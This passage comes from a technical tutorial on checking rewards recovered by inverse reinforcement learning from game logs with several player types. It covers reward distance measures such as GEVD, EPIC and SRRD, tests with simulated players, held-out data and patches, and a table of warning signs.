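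With several types, the researcher also has to decide which recovered reward to compare with which true one. Earlier studies averaged the EVD over the trajectories in a sample. Snoswell and colleagues compare the two sets of rewards directly, using the pairing that loses the least:

GEVD = the smallest possible Σ wᵢⱼ EVD(true reward i, recovered reward j)

Here wᵢⱼ is the share of the population paired in this way. The shares for each true type must add up to its true share, and those for each recovered type to its estimated share. If the analysis finds the fighters' reward with a share of 50% and the explorers' reward twice, with shares of 30% and 20%, the GEVD is zero. If it finds each reward once but with shares of 70% and 30%, a fifth of the population is paired with the wrong reward, with a loss of 4 units each, so the GEVD is 0.8. Duplicate types therefore don't raise the GEVD, and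 missing a type with 2% of the players raises it very little.

### Comparing rewards directly

EVD requires a complete planning run for each reward. If the resulting policy is bad, the planner may be at fault and not the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that avoids planning. It first converts each reward R to a standard form that shaping cannot change:

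C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

where s′ is the next state, A is a randomly drawn action, and S and S′ are randomly drawn states. Any potential added to R also enters the averages with the opposite sign and cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards 0.71, and exactly opposite rewards 1. With the three quests weighted equally, the pooled reward has a distance of 0.75 from both the fighters' and the explorers' rewards, slightly farther than an uncorrelated reward would be, despite its perfect fit.

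EPIC ignores scale, so the distance between weights of (4, 0) and (2, 0) is zero, even though a player with the first weights chooses Fight 82% of the time and a player with the second chooses it 63% of the time. A researcher who wants to predict choices also needs the likelihood.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the value lost by acting optimally on the wrong reward, even if the transition rule changes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this guarantee covers only optimal policies. They define regret more broadly and show that EPIC then sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret. Their own family of distances sets both, but it depends on the transition rule, so a patch can change the distance between two unchanged rewards.

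EPIC also depends on which transitions the researcher includes, and game logs cover few of the possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid with 100 cells. Counting every pair of cells gives at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages include the missing transitions, which can distort the distance. The paper's alternative, SRRD, adds terms to the standard form to reduce this error. In tests that identified agents from rewards recovered by IRL, SRRD made rewards from the same agent look more alike and rewards from different agents less alike. A researcher could run a similar check on real players by fitting a reward to each half of a player's log and testing whether those two rewards are closer to each other than to other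 players' rewards.

### A good fit with the wrong reward

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) ranks measures by strictness, from choosing the same best action to matching the whole reward. A recovered reward can pass one measure and fail the next. Gleave and colleagues show how badly a recovered reward can fail in a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways, trained a new policy on each, and scored the policies by the true reward. Scores nearer zero are better. They computed the distances between the learned and true rewards on transitions from a policy that moved at random.

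| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons between trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

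Adversarial IRL trains an imitating policy along with the reward. In the original maze, both imitators scored between −5.5 and −5.0, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone who judged the two rewards by the imitators' behaviour would have accepted them. The rewards were probably reasonable along the paths the imitators took but wrong elsewhere, and a newly trained policy leaves those paths.

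Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward so that distance measures would understate how much it differs from the true reward. The two rewards are equal except near one remote spot, where Mirage is higher than it is at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot, so the distance computed from random play is only 0.02. The distance rose to 0.40 when they used a mixture of random and expert play, which gets around the wall and then wanders.

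Unlike the maze, a game log has no true reward to compare the recovered rewards with. The first test below supplies one, and the later tests move towards real players.

### Simulated players with known rewards

The researcher uses the fitted types to simulate as many players as the real log contains, with sessions of the same length, and reruns the whole analysis, including the choice of K. All the measures above can now be computed because the simulated players' true types are known. If the analysis cannot recover those types, its results on real players deserve little trust.

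This first simulation is the easiest case, because the players follow the model exactly. Luo and colleagues point out that recovering artificial traits tests inference only under the assumptions used to generate them. The researcher should therefore repeat the simulation with players who violate the model's assumptions. Some might hold false beliefs about where the treasure is, some might vary in consistency, and some might have a motive that the features leave out. The size of the resulting errors suggests how much to worry about each assumption.

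*Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, 2026) uses a more elaborate test of this kind. Its artificial players fly a spaceship in a scrolling shooter and have four traits, each a number from 0 to 1: skill at dodging, liking for pickups, aggression, and readiness to use special abilities. Each number controls one part of the program. For example, the program chooses at random every two seconds whether the ship can pursue pickups, and the liking for pickups is the probability that it can.

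Setting a trait's value in a program may not affect play, so Lu and colleagues tested each trait at six levels, with five runs per level, before using it. They required that a separate measure of behaviour rise or fall steadily with the trait (a rank correlation of at least 0.6), that the other traits' measures stay the same, and that the levels be distinguishable from random variation. All four traits passed. The same check suits simulated players with reward weights, because if raising a player's weight on exploration does not change how they play this game, no method can recover the weight from the log.

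Several methods then estimated the traits from records of 90 sessions. The records listed the opportunities a player declined as well as those the player took. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true traits, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Method | Dodging | Pickups | Aggression | Abilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on 17 measured features | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
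| Language model (GPT-5.6-sol) reading the record | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One hand-picked statistic per trait | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Eight clusters of similar sessions | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The regression was trained on 210 sessions labelled with the players' true traits, and nobody can obtain such labels for real people. The language model received a table of about 100 labelled examples and the two sessions most similar to the one it was reading. The eight clusters did poorly, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because the artificial players had adjustable traits and no built-in types.

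A player's liking for pickups was hard to infer with any method because of the level design. Pickups appeared mostly when the player destroyed an enemy, so a ship that fought little rarely had one to collect or ignore. Pairs of sessions with nearly identical behaviour differed in this trait by 82% as much as random pairs did. Lu and colleagues then built a level that supplied pickups regardless of fighting, and the language model's correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.92. In a separate test, they removed from the records the opportunities that players had declined. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.59 for abilities and from 0.39 to 0.35 for pickups, but rose slightly for aggression.

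An IRL analysis can fail in the same way. A reward weight near zero may mean that the player was indifferent or never had the choice, so each weight should come with a count of how often the player had that choice in the log. Lu and colleagues did not infer rewards, and dodging is an ability rather than a motive, so their scores do not show how well IRL would have done.

### Reruns from other starting points

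The next test is to repeat the fit from many starting points and compare the recovered rewards, because solutions with nearly the same likelihood can have very different rewards. The GEVD can measure how much two runs disagree if the rewards from one are treated as the true ones. The researcher should compute it in both directions, since EVD is not symmetrical. A player who is indifferent to everything loses nothing by acting on any reward, but a treasure hunter can lose a great deal by acting on the indifferent player's reward.

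If the runs disagree, the groups or the rewards may be unstable. Mone and Oliehoek note that it is hard to tell which went wrong when a method learns both together. One can check by fixing the groups from a single run and refitting only the rewards from several starting points. If the rewards now agree, the instability comes from how the method assigns players to groups.

Agreement between runs rules out an unlucky starting point, but not a mistake that all the runs share, such as a missing feature. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, and trusting larger clusters of similar rewards more. This comparison should reveal an error specific to one method, but not a false assumption common to all of them.

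### New moves, new players, later sessions

Luo and colleagues observe that the three ways to hold out data test different things. Held-out moves by known players show whether the model has merely memorised examples. Held-out players show whether the types describe the wider population. Later sessions by known players show whether a player's estimated type stays useful over time.

The fair way to test the mixture on new players is to sort each player by an early stretch of play and score the predictions for the rest. In the quest example, the mixture predicts a newcomer's first choice no better than the pooled reward does, so scoring only first choices would show no benefit from types. After the newcomer has chosen Fight once, the mixture gives a second Fight about 80% probability, while the pooled reward still gives it 42%.

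### How much does splitting add?

A model with several types should also beat a shared model that partly allows for differences between players. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison on 91 card games in *PREFER*. Their players were language-model agents with five written personas, such as a thrill seeker and a lover of elegant systems. After each game, separate evaluations scored twelve aspects of the experience, including mastery and immersion, from 1 to 5. They also gave an overall preference rating on a scale up to 10. The task was to predict the preference rating for unseen games from their twelve scores.

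| Predictor | Average error | Pairs of games in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Each persona's average rating | 1.090 | 50.0% |
| One formula for everybody | 0.880 | 81.3% |
| Shared weights, with a separate rating level for each persona | 0.785 | 81.6% |
| Separate weights for each persona | 0.740 | 82.0% |

Separate weights reduced the error by only about 0.046 points more than shared weights did. They did better for four of the five personas and about equally well for the thrill seeker. The shared weights had already achieved 87% of the improvement over the persona averages. Allowing for generous and harsh raters lowered the error by 0.095, about twice as much as separate weights did, but a rating level doesn't affect which game a persona prefers. The ordering of games matters more for choice, and separate weights ordered about 60 more of the 14,785 pairs correctly than shared weights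 did, a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

One set of weights did nearly as well as five, even though the personas were written to be different. Having distinct players therefore does not necessarily mean that a game needs distinct rewards. A studio would want a larger gain before maintaining five models, particularly if each is fitted to data from fewer players.

The personas may still have wanted different things despite the small gap. Each separate predictor estimated its twelve weights from 90 games, while the shared one had 450 observations, so splitting was at a disadvantage that would shrink with more data. The average also includes many pairs of games that all the personas may rank the same way, and splitting cannot help with those. A designer needs to know the gain on choices where the types disagree. That gain is large for fighters and explorers, who disagree about most quests.

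The agents also differ from human players, and the predictors predict ratings from other ratings rather than inferring rewards from moves. Chai and colleagues then used separate predictors to revise 30 games for each persona. The average rating rose by 0.407 points, although 107 of the 150 ratings did not change. They compared this method with other ways of revising games, but not with revisions guided by the shared weights, so the improvement is not evidence that separate predictors work better than shared weights.

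### Prediction after a change to the game

A patch to the game tests whether the recovered rewards can predict play under new rules, which is their purpose. The researcher freezes each type's reward and each player's responsibilities before the patch, computes policies under the new rules, and compares them with what the same players then do. The pooled reward and the old frequencies of each action are useful baselines. In simulation, the researcher can directly measure the value lost in the changed game. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this loss separately from the error in the reward, which helps identify the errors that cause large losses.

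The change has to be one for which the competing rewards lead to different predictions. Removing the Explore quest works because the predicted share of players choosing Fight then differs by 26 percentage points between the mixture and the pooled reward. With 1,000 players, chance moves the share by about 1.6 percentage points, so the result would be enough to tell the two apart. Giving the hero a new hat would not distinguish them. Gleave and colleagues give a subtler example, with two rewards for a small grid that has a dangerous edge. Both rewards have the same best route when every step goes where the walker intends, but if the floor becomes slippery, the best route under one of them includes a detour away from the edge. The EPIC distance of 0.27 shows in advance that the rewards differ, but ordinary play on the dry floor would not.

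If the predictions fail at first but improve over the following weeks without a refit, the players were probably still learning the new version, and the reward may be sound.

### What players say

Asking players comes last because their answers are the hardest evidence to interpret. Lu and colleagues warn that using questionnaires to validate inference from behaviour can be circular. Researchers often turn to behaviour because they distrust self-reports, so they cannot then treat those self-reports as the truth. Either the answers or the inferred rewards may be wrong if they disagree, and even when they agree, both may reflect how the player would like to be seen.

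Questionnaires are still useful as extra evidence, especially if the questions are about choices. Players asked "Are you an explorer?" may give a flattering answer. Asking whether they would give up a chest to see a new valley is closer to what a reward function predicts, and the researcher can write down the predicted answer beforehand.

Another check is to adapt the game to a player's inferred type and see how the player does. Lu and colleagues had five artificial players of different abilities play levels adapted to their true traits, the inferred traits or the wrong traits, as well as standard levels and easier ones. With one run per case, four of the five survived with the true traits, four with the inferred traits, none with the wrong traits, two on the standard levels and three on the easier ones. The wrong-trait condition is worth including in tests with real players, because without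 it an improvement might be explained by any change that makes the game easier.

Lu and colleagues also tested two kinds of levels with 12 people, one based on behaviour and the other on a questionnaire. Ability scores rose above the baseline for everyone on the behaviour-based levels, while on the questionnaire-based levels some rose and others fell. The scores came from the researchers' own language-model reader, not from the players, so the pilot does not show which levels people preferred.

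### Signs of failure

The researcher can detect some failures by inspecting the fitted model itself, but detecting others requires outside facts such as win rates or patch dates.

| Failure | Signs | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate types | Two rewards predict nearly the same play in every situation, and merging them hardly lowers the held-out likelihood | Fit one reward to both groups and lower K |
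| A type with a tiny share | It contains a handful of players and vanishes in some reruns | Read those players' logs for crashes, idle sessions and automated accounts. If the play looks genuine, collect more of it before describing the type |
| Responsibilities near one half | The model remains unsure about many players even after many moves | Count how often those players faced a choice on which the two rewards disagree, and add such choices to the game if there are few |
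| Types that track skill level | Win rate predicts a player's type, and players change type as they improve | Refit with each player's own chances of success in the transition rule, so that the model does not mistake skill for taste |
| Rewards that fail after a patch | The pooled reward or old habits predict the same players better, and the weights jump in a refit | Check whether the features cover the new options, whether players knew about the change, and whether the anchor action still means the same thing |
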